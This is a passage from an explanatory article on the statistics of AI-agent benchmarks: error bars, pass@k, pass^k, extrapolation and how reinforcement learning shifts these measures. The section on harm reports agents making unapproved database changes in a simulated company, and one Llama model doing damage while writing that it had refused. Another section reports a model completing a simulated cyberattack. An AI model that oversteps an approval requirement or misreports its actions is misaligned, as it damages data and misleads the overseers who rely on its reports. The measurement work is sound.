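A benchmark score has a second source of error if it is meant to describe tasks beyond the benchmark. The authors of a benchmark could have chosen other tasks, and the agent might have found them easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources. For M tasks with n attempts each, the variance of the average pass rate is

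variance = (variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × n)

More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

To illustrate the difference, they drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 20 attempts at each, for 400 results with an average of 48.25%. Grouping the results by task gives a standard error of 0.073. Treating them as results from 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, about a third of the correct figure. When they added attempts on the same 20 tasks, this second estimate kept shrinking, although the tasks were no more varied than before.

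Noise within tasks would by itself give a standard error of only 0.020, compared with the total of 0.073. Because variances add, differences between tasks make up about 93% of the total variance. Doubling the attempts on each task would lower the standard error from 0.073 to 0.072, while spending the same money on 20 new tasks would lower it to about 0.052.

The right error to report is 0.020 for a claim about only these 20 tasks, and 0.073 for a claim about the wider population they represent. The pooled figure of 0.025 is wrong for both. Enough attempts can make the first error as small as desired, but they cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks. The 0.073 figure assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population, which may not be true of a hand-picked benchmark.

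The variance of a pass@k estimate likewise combines the noise within each task, given by the exact variance above, with the variance of 1 − (1 − p)^k across tasks. The number of attempts per task matters more for pass@k than for pass@1. With success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 20 attempts per task, noise within tasks makes up 9% of the variance for pass@1 and 28% for pass@10.

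When two agents attempt the same tasks, differences between tasks largely cancel out of the comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows. On the benchmark's 104 booking tasks, the average pass rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two scores had come from separate sets of tasks, the 9.3-point gain would have had a standard error of 4.8 points, making it borderline statistically significant. Comparing the models task by task gave a standard error of 1.1 points. A difference can therefore look uncertain from two published scores and their separate error bars even when the underlying results establish it clearly.

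### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri and colleagues propose to stop ranking models by pass@k and to estimate success probabilities directly. Their method starts from a prior, a distribution describing what is known about p before any attempts. The standard choice is uniform, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After c passes in n attempts, Bayes' rule turns this into a new distribution for p, called the posterior, with

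mean = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (n + 3)

The benchmark estimate is the average of these means, and its variance is the sum of the task variances divided by M². After 0 passes in 10 attempts, the estimate for a task is 0.083 with a standard deviation of 0.077, so the estimated error is not zero. The upper 95% limit on p is 0.24, close to the 0.26 found above. The method also handles partial credit by replacing pass and fail with several weighted categories.

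With the uniform prior and equal numbers of attempts, this method always ranks models in the same order as their average pass rates. It also provides a usable error bar and a rule against declaring a winner when the intervals overlap. In one simulation, two artificial models had true average pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the better model ranked first only 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% took about 200 attempts per question.

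Their main evidence against pass@k is that its rankings settle slowly. They ran 11 models 80 times on each problem from several mathematics competitions and measured how many runs it took for a ranking to match the final one and stay that way. On HMMT 2025, their method needed about 44 runs on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49.

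But the final ranking in this test was by average pass rate over all 80 runs, which is a pass@1 ranking. Pass@8 is still needed to find out which model solves more tasks within eight tries, and it may rank two models differently from pass@1 no matter how many runs there are. The experiment is good evidence that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model has the higher pass@1.

The overlap formula lets evaluators estimate the error of pass@k without repeatedly resampling the data. This addresses another objection from Hariri and colleagues, that pass@k has no closed-form variance and so requires such resampling. They are right that the estimate is unstable when k is close to n. Evaluators can fix this by running several times more attempts than k or by reporting a smaller k.

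The uniform prior can make estimates for hard benchmarks both too high and too certain. If an agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks that are all impossible for it, every task gets an estimate of 0.083, so the benchmark estimate is 8.3%. The method treats the 100 errors as independent, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so the true value of zero is more than ten standard deviations below the estimate. Because the prior treats all success probabilities as equally likely for each task, it pushes every estimate upward, and averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this shared error.

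Hariri and colleagues also tried using results from an earlier version of a model as the prior for its successor. In simulations, this improved the ranking when the new model had made few attempts, but too much old data limited further improvement as attempts accumulated. Their interval, like the 0.020 in the simulation of 20 tasks, describes uncertainty only for the questions in the benchmark. A claim about a wider population of tasks also has to account for the variation between tasks.

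### Predicting pass@k for more attempts than were run

Some questions concern values of k too large to run in practice. A company whose model answers millions of requests may want to know how often a harmful request gets through its safeguards at least once in 10,000 tries. The standard estimator is undefined when k exceeds the number of attempts per task, so with only a few dozen attempts, any answer has to rely on a statistical model of how success probabilities are distributed across tasks.

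Kazdan and colleagues criticise the most common approach, which plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, fits a straight line and extends it to larger k. The fit treats the points as independent measurements with equal variances, but they all come from the same attempts and their variances differ. The curve may follow a power law only at values of k beyond the data, or not at all. In their tests, the extended line often predicted success rates above 100%.

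They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to the success probabilities of all the tasks together. They choose the two parameters, α and β, that make the observed counts most likely. The prediction is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. Because this prior is fitted to the whole benchmark, many tasks without passes will shift it toward zero, whereas the uniform prior stays the same whatever the results.

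They also give more attempts to the tasks with the fewest passes so far, for a reason related to the variance formula. For a simpler estimator, they show that the ideal number of attempts on a task is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1), which peaks at p = 1/(2k), as the variance does. They could not easily isolate the benefit of this step on real data, but it helped considerably in simulations with a few very hard tasks.

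The whole method was tested on existing sets of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering programming contests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. It predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from budgets of about one to 100 attempts per problem. Its predictions were the closest to the measured values across the models and datasets, while an earlier way of fitting a beta distribution consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

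These results support the method on those datasets, but a fitted curve can't supply information that the attempts lack. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data would not make the prediction correct if the true success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution. For example, a beta distribution never puts a fraction of the tasks at exactly p = 0, so its prediction always climbs toward 100% as k grows. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks have broken graders that nothing can pass, the true curve can't rise above 90%.

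Suppose an agent fails all 100 attempts on each of 30 tasks in a 100-task benchmark. If those 30 tasks are impossible, their pass@10,000 is zero. If each attempt at them instead has a success probability of p = 0.0001, there is still a 74% chance of seeing all 3,000 failures, yet their pass@10,000 is 63%. The benchmark score at k = 10,000 differs by 19 points between these two cases, and the data hardly favour either. *Extrapolation is an assumption* (Dewasurendra, 2026) studies this problem and, according to Milletarì and Kundu, derives confidence intervals for pass@k and the limits on what data can identify beyond the number of attempts run.

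The standard estimator can still be used to bound pass@k for k larger than n, the number of attempts per task, without assuming a distribution. Pass@k never falls as k grows, so pass@n is a lower limit. Each further attempt adds no more to the score than the one before, which gives an upper limit. The last attempt's contribution, pass@n minus pass@(n − 1), is estimated by the share of tasks with exactly one pass, divided by n. Apart from sampling error, another n attempts can therefore add at most the share of tasks with exactly one pass. If an agent made 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks and solved six of them exactly once, its pass@40 should be no more than about six points above its pass@20.

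This limit works well for doubling the number of attempts. For a hundredfold increase, it multiplies the share and any error in it by 99, so six tasks out of 100 are enough to put the upper limit above 100%.

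## Pass@k compared with success on one attempt and on every attempt

Repeated attempts at a task can answer three questions about an agent: how often one try works, whether retries can rescue the task, and whether success repeats. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") answers the last of these. It is the probability that all k independent attempts pass, which for a single task is p^k. For an agent that passes 70% of its attempts, three attempts give very different numbers:

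| Question | Measure | One task | p = 0.7, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does one try work? | pass@1 | p | 70% |
| Can retries rescue the task? | pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 97% |
| Does success repeat? | pass^k | p^k | 34% |

For the same agent, pass@k rises above 99.9% and pass^k falls to 3% with ten attempts. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting all three measures because none can replace the others.

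Pass^k on a benchmark is the average of the pass^k on each task, so it depends on how an agent's successes are spread across the tasks. The two agents compared earlier both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the one that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass^10 of 50%, while the one with a 50% chance of solving each task has a pass^10 of about 0.1%.

On a single task, pass@k minus pass^k is the chance that k attempts, such as those in a training group, include at least one pass and at least one failure. For three attempts, this simplifies to 3p(1 − p), which is zero when the agent always or never succeeds and peaks at 75% when p = 0.5. So the gap widens and then narrows as an agent gets better at a task.

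### Where pass^k came from

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service. It had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to look up and change records while following a written company policy. The grader compared the final database with the one correct outcome and checked that the agent had given the customer the necessary information. The customer made the same request in varying words across runs, so pass^k measured whether the agent could handle that request every time despite differences in the conversation.

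To estimate pass^k from c passes in n attempts, they count the sets of k attempts that contain only passes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With seven passes in ten attempts and k = 3, all three attempts pass in 35 of the 120 possible sets, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29%. Cubing the observed pass rate instead gives 34%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this shortcut is biased upward and that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k is biased downward. If the true pass rate is 0.7, pass^3 is 34.3%, but the shortcut gives 38.6% on average over repeated samples of ten attempts.

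In the original experiments, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved a fair number of tasks almost every time and many of the others only some of the time.

### Does the gap widen as agents improve?

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 tasks covering office workflows, visual material and professional consultations. Each model attempts each task three times, and an attempt passes if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1. The researchers then ran three newer models on the 161 workflow tasks and compared each with its predecessor.

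| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |

Ye, Liu and colleagues conclude that the difference between pass@3 and pass^3 grows as models advance. It grew in all three pairs, but by only one task for GLM. For Claude Opus, the number of tasks with mixed results rose from 16 to 26. Chance variation between runs would give that increase a standard error of between 3 and 6.5 tasks, so the increase is probably real.

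Across the 14 models in the main test, the pattern is closer to the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3 on the workflow tasks and the smallest gap. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 had pass^3 scores of 42.2% and 36.6%, and gaps of about 30 percentage points.

The formula 3p(1 − p) can explain both patterns. When a new model begins to solve tasks that its predecessor never solved, p for those tasks rises from 0 toward the middle of its range, and the gap widens. The gap closes only if later models solve those tasks consistently. The newer models were also more reliable on this benchmark, scoring 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on pass^3 than their predecessors. The gap widened mostly because the share of tasks they could solve at least once rose even more.

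A separate experiment gives better evidence that reliability can fall while pass@k stays high. Ye, Liu and colleagues made the agents' calls to simulated office services fail or stall at random. When 60% of calls were affected, Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, while its pass@3 fell by about four percentage points. Another model's pass^3 fell by 24 points. Agents could usually work around the faults in at least one of three attempts, but not reliably in all three.

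### How much scores vary between runs

Many published agent scores come from one attempt per task. On one task in *SaaS-Bench*, a Qwen model earned 80% of the credit in one run and 10% in another, while a Gemini model earned 10% in its first two runs and 70% in its third. A report of one run per model could therefore show either model ahead.

Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces this noise but does not remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore come from a lucky run.

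They also calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement requires nine runs of each agent on the whole benchmark. A one-point improvement requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. That would be 18,000 attempts per agent, or nearly eight billion tokens at the study's average number of tokens per attempt.

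The same data show how far the three measures can diverge on real software bugs:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview fixes about half the bugs in at least one of five tries, but fewer than one in six on every try. Retries can also partly make up for a poor harness. At temperature zero in R2E-Gym, allowing five tries raised Devstral-2's score from 35.4% to about 60%, close to its single-attempt score in nano-agent.

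Lowering the temperature does not always make an agent more consistent. In nano-agent, reducing it from 1.0 to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 from 31.4% to 20.4%, and its scores varied just as much between runs.

### Consistency without success

Pass^k rewards an agent for being both capable and consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times. The tasks were 165 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier review had found to be free of errors. Their outcome consistency score is the average over tasks of

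(2 × pass rate − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, though its pass^k is zero. With only five runs, the score is somewhat inflated, since an agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The formula for consistency may also explain part of the result. If the true success probability p replaces the pass rate, the formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so when an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency falls from 1 to 0 even though it has become more useful.

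That arithmetic does not explain their broader finding. They combined consistency, robustness (how well an agent handles tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) into one score. Over the two years of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. They tested only these two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

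Rabanser and colleagues argue against relying on greater capability alone to make agents reliable. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They add that two agents with the same accuracy can need very different handling. When an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, its developers can work on those tasks and its users can avoid them, but neither is possible when it fails on different tasks each time.

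### Choosing a measure for the use

Pass@k suits mathematical proofs that a computer can check and code with trustworthy tests. In both cases, the user needs only one success, and the grader discards failed attempts, which waste compute but do no other harm. The most useful k is the number of attempts the user's budget allows. The case for pass@k weakens quickly if the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers, especially on hard tasks.

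When a person has to check the work, pass@1 is usually more informative. Someone using a coding assistant can reject a bad draft, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this check for the wide adoption of such assistants despite their mistakes. But reading five drafts to find a good one takes time, which pass@5 doesn't measure. Brainstorming is an exception, because a user who asks for ideas may want each attempt to be different.

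Pass^k was originally proposed for customer service. Most customers make a request once, so the share who get the right result is pass@1 rather than pass^k. Pass^k shows whether the company treats identical requests alike. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases and denies it in the other two, which is unfair to customers and could expose the company to legal claims. If pass^k is close to pass@1, the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request, which the company can send to its staff.

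Pass^k more literally describes a job that an agent repeats without supervision. A weekly payroll run that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting through a year without a failure. The obvious k here is 52, the number of runs in a year. When there is no natural value for k, choosing a large one can make almost any agent look bad, since even p = 0.99 gives a pass^100 of 37%.

A high pass@k offers no protection when actions can't be undone, because the failed attempts have consequences too. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent must notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. The right response is to ask which one. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts, because the grader gives no credit to an agent that emails one of them without asking. Another attempt would only have sent another email. The important measure in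 such cases is how often a single attempt does harm, which a grader may not record if it checks only whether the task was completed.

### What retries cost

Running k attempts side by side costs about k times as much as running one. If a reliable grader checks each attempt as it finishes, the agent can stop at the first pass, and the average number of attempts is

(1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

If the agent stops at its first success, it makes an average of 1.4 attempts when p = 0.7 and the limit is three, and 63 when p = 0.01 and the limit is 100. Stopping early therefore saves a smaller share of the attempts on hard tasks, where retries are most needed. Pass^k requires repeated attempts only during evaluation, since an agent in use needs just one attempt per task.

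Several attempts by a cheap model can succeed about as often as one attempt by an expensive model. On the Claw-Eval workflow tasks, an attempt cost $0.63 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.11 with GLM 5 Turbo. Three attempts by GLM 5 Turbo cost $0.33 and produced at least one pass on 73.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's pass@3 and pass^3 imply a single-attempt success rate between 74% and 77%. Three attempts by GLM 5 Turbo therefore roughly matched one by Claude Opus 4.6 for about half the price, provided that something could identify the successful attempt.

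Milletarì and Kundu warn that an agent that eventually succeeds at a long job through retries may still be a poor choice if each attempt takes a lot of time and computing. For example, if each attempt takes two hours and costs $100, success on the third attempt takes six hours and costs $300.

### The same arithmetic applied to harm

If a "pass" means that an agent causes damage, pass@k becomes the chance that it causes damage at least once in k runs. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured such damage on 20 tasks in a simulated company by restoring the database before each run and comparing its contents before and after. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop when it reached a change to a computer system that needed a committee's approval. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs (16%).

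A single test run would miss this problem 84% of the time. Ten runs would all miss it about 18% of the time, and it takes 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Ten test runs therefore have an 82% chance of revealing the problem, and the problem is just as likely to occur at least once in ten runs in real use.

The 16% figure has a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 33%. Bringing the chance of missing the problem below 5% would take eight runs if the true rate is 33%, and more than 50 if it is 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so the results do not measure how common it is in ordinary use. The damage was intermittent in these tests. Across nine models and 2,128 runs, no model damaged the database on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs in 16.

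An ordinary pass rate can hide this kind of harm. On the approval task, the three models in Khurdi's main test did damage in 20 runs, and the benchmark's original grader marked 18 of those as successes because it checked only the status of two records, while the agents had changed other fields. One Llama model did damage in 12 of 16 runs while writing that it had refused to make the change. Pass^k calculated from such a grader's results would measure how reliably the agent completes the task, whether or not it does damage.

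### Retries in tests of dangerous capabilities

When developers test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an occasional success matters because an attacker may be able to try again. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success probability is 20%, a test with one attempt would miss this ability 80% of the time, and a test with three attempts about half the time.

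An evaluation can run each task many times and still report pass@1. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's capabilities and risks, includes results on 35 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. According to notes on the card titled *Cybench*, Anthropic ran each challenge 10 times with Mythos Preview and 30 times with earlier models, and reported pass@1. The extra attempts made the average more precise, but the score gave no extra credit for challenges the model could solve only occasionally.

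The notes do not explain the choice of 10 or 30. The smaller number may have seemed sufficient for Mythos Preview, which scored 100%, as Claude Opus 4.6 had before it. The choice of measure matters more for a model that scores below 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass@1 of 96%. It might have failed one of the 35 challenges on every attempt and another occasionally, or it might have been able to solve all 35 and failed only occasionally. An attacker with enough retries would solve every challenge only in the second case.

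The best k for a safety test would be the number of tries a real attacker could make. That number is large when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target software, where failures have few consequences and nobody is watching. It may be very small against a live network, because one failed attempt can alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

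## What the gap between pass@1 and pass@k says about training

RLVR can only reinforce successes that an agent already produces. If an agent solves a task once in ten attempts, training has a success to reinforce, so a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k suggests that training could help.

*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) treats the gap between pass@1 and pass@10 as reliability that training could recover. It studies a model that writes plans for embodied agents such as robots. Before reinforcement learning, the model's pass@10 was 97.0% on one set of tasks and 99.0% on another, which was 11.6 and 7.6 points above its pass@1. On the first set, the model passed all ten attempts on 61% of the tasks and none on 3%. The other 36% had both successes and failures to compare.

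Using the gap between pass@1 and pass@k to predict how much training will help assumes that the rare successes will turn up during training, that the gap shows how much the model can gain from them, and that the model won't lose other successes along the way.

### Which tasks make the gap large

For a single task with success probability p per attempt, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k − p. With k = 2, the gap is p(1 − p), which is the variance of one pass-or-fail result. It peaks at p = 0.5, where a training group is also most likely to contain both passes and failures. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) treats this as the most informative point for training and steers groups of eight attempts toward four passes. The gap between pass@1 and pass@2 is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model can learn from a task.

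A larger k moves the peak of the gap toward harder tasks. The gap is largest at p ≈ 0.23 when k = 10 and at p ≈ 0.045 when k = 100. At p ≈ 0.045, a group of eight attempts contains a pass only 31% of the time. A gap measured with k far above the group size therefore comes largely from tasks on which a training group will seldom contain a pass.

### How well the gap predicts the result

Milletarì and Kundu accept that the gap can motivate training, but warn that it describes repeated sampling from the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds" what training can achieve. Results in Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) illustrate both points. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with GRPO and tested it on two benchmarks. The gaps below are for the base model, before this training.

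| Percentage points | Omni-MATH | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from pass@1 to pass@4 | 12.2 | 26.5 |
| Gap from pass@1 to pass@16 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| Gap from pass@1 to pass@256 | 58.9 | 61.7 |
| Gain in pass@1 from training | 14.9 | 39.6 |

On both benchmarks, training raised pass@1 by more than the initial gap between pass@1 and pass@4, so that gap did not limit the gain. The initial gaps between pass@1 and pass@256 were nearly equal, but pass@1 rose more than two and a half times as much on MATH500 as on the other benchmark. The gaps at k = 4 and k = 16 were larger on MATH500, so they did rank the two benchmarks correctly by gain.

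Raising k further doesn't give a useful bound either. A language model assigns almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve nearly any problem that has a short written answer.

Other studies use pass@k to choose which version of a model to train. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes choosing the version with the best pass@k at large k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that versions with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, which is useful but mostly shows that the stronger models remained stronger.

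*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the gap helps predict training results. It compared 15 runs that started from models with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example solutions. The best pass@10 during reinforcement learning had a correlation of −0.75 with starting pass@1 and +0.57 with starting pass@64, so the models that did best tended to start with a low pass@1 and a high pass@64. But starting pass@64 ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2%, which makes it hard to use for choosing between models. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better predictor. Measured ten steps into training, it had a correlation of +0.82 with the best pass@10.

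The gap between pass@1 and pass@k does not show which tasks will improve with training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two mathematics competition problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each, so the estimated gap was the same on both for every k. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

### The dispute over what RLVR adds

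A model can improve by becoming more reliable on tasks it already sometimes solves, or by learning to solve new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to distinguish the two. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) against their base models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

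Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On the GSM8K benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved less than 5% of the time. When they ran the training themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. They concluded that RLVR made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, an effect often called sharpening. They left open whether much longer training, or agents that interact with an environment over many turns, would behave differently.

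Zhou calls the reversal "pass@k inversion". It was small in Zhou's own experiment. On Omni-MATH, the trained model led by 14.9 points at k = 1 and 3.0 points at k = 64, but trailed by 0.8 points at k = 256. On MATH500, the trained model still led by a point at k = 256.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, report an apparently opposite result. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, with an earlier method called AGRO, and with their own method, GGPO. All three trained models beat the base model at every k tested, on 1,506 problems from five mathematics benchmarks.

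| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.2% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| GRPO | 42.6% | 61.4% | 69.4% |
| AGRO | 45.1% | 62.0% | 69.2% |
| GGPO | 46.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% |

These figures come from one training run per method, and k stops at 32. Zhou's trained model was also ahead at k = 64, so the two studies are consistent over the range they share. The leads in the second study shrink as k grows. GRPO's lead over the base model falls from 23 points at k = 1 to 7 at k = 32, losing about 3.6 points with each of the last two doublings. If this trend continued, the base model would catch GRPO at around k = 115 and GGPO at around k = 250. This straight-line extrapolation is rough, but both values fall in the range where other studies found crossings.

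The studies also differ in their settings:

| | Yue and colleagues | Zhou | Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Several, mostly 7 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training updates | Varied | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Sampling temperature in tests | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Token limit per answer | 16,384 for mathematics | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Largest k | Up to 1,024 | 256 | 32 |

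Training length explains less than the table suggests. Zhou used 2,048 attempts per update, while Zhang and Zhang used 256, so both trained on about two million attempts in total. (Zhang and Zhang generated more than that, but discarded groups with uniform results.)

The effect of longer training on large-k performance also varies. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k at the largest k fell sharply for about 160 steps, then rose slowly along with pass@1. In one of Zhou's runs, pass@1 was the same after 1,000 updates as after 300, but pass@256 had fallen from 70.2% to 68.4%.

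The token limit may matter more. A model fails if it runs out of tokens before answering, and Yang found that base models run out much more often. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. The base model never overtook DeepScaleR at that limit. Their pass@k curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but by too little to rule out chance, and at 32,000 the crossing was statistically significant. Zhang and Zhang's 2,048-token limit could have hidden a crossing in the same way, though they don't report how often each model ran out.

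### When the crossing is real

The evidence for many published crossings is weaker than it looks. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculated a confidence band for the whole difference between the curves, and counted a crossing only if the band showed a clear lead at a small k and a clear deficit at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models at the usual token limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

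Inversion does occur in some models. Yang also tested four models on 1,060 new problems with a 32,000-token limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about k = 11 and k = 63, while the two with 7 billion showed no significant loss up to k = 128. Separately, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and measured pass@k directly up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

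So the loss is real for some models, but it usually appears only after tens or hundreds of attempts. It also doesn't settle whether RLVR adds abilities. Suppose training raises a task's success probability from 0.0001 to 0.5. Strictly speaking, training only made the model more reliable at a task it could already solve. But the base model would have needed about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, so the ability is new in practice for anyone paying for those attempts.

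### How training loses tasks

Zhou found the damage concentrated in what the paper calls boundary tasks, which the base model solves on less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256. Training lowered pass@256 on these tasks by 39 points. (The number of tasks lost is less clear, since one of Zhou's tables lists about 650 lost boundary tasks and another lists about 200 lost tasks of all kinds.)

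Zhou's explanation starts with groups in which every attempt fails. When the success rate p is 0.01, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. These groups give no learning signal, so they don't keep the right answer from becoming less likely. Meanwhile, updates from easier tasks change the same parameters and make the model's answers less varied. The rare solution can become even rarer before training ever samples it, which leaves little chance of reinforcing it.

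In Yang's data, not all hard tasks get worse this way. When the base model solved a problem only once in 128 or 256 attempts and the trained model could still solve it, the trained model was typically two to seven times as likely to do so. The loss at large k came from 2–3% of the problems the base model had solved. On these, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to start from.

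Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that raising pass@1 always involves some loss. Suppose one strategy always solves eight tasks out of ten but never the other two, which only a second strategy solves, and the second strategy fails on the first eight. A model that picks the first strategy 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 56% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training raises that share to 99%, pass@1 climbs to 79% and pass@10 drops to 82%. Liu proves that when every strategy is the only way to solve some tasks, any gain in pass@1 must make the model less likely to solve at least one task. If the hardest tasks become less likely to be solved, the base model's pass@k is certain to overtake the trained model's at large k.

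The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies on every task. A real model's strategy can depend on the task, and training can teach it which to use. Liu shows that no inversion occurs with a separate policy for each task and exact training updates. Zhou's results also suggest that the trade-off is weaker in practice. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on tasks where the base model had failed all eight trial attempts. With this constraint, pass@1 was 29.0% and pass@256 was 73.0%, both higher than for the base model and for ordinary GRPO.

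The tasks with the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@k at large k have the most room to improve, but they include the tasks the model is most likely to stop solving after training. This complicates decisions about where to direct compute.

### Agents before and after training

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a thousand attempts are affordable. For agents, the best before-and-after comparison is Milletarì and Kundu's Thinkingbox experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B. Besides the booking tasks described earlier, reinforcement fine-tuning raised pass@1 in all four of the other business scenarios:

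| Scenario | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Tasks with a higher pass rate | Tasks with a lower pass rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Auto insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Consulting | 45.7% | 54.5% | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 45 | 16 | 37 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 69 | 28 | 7 |

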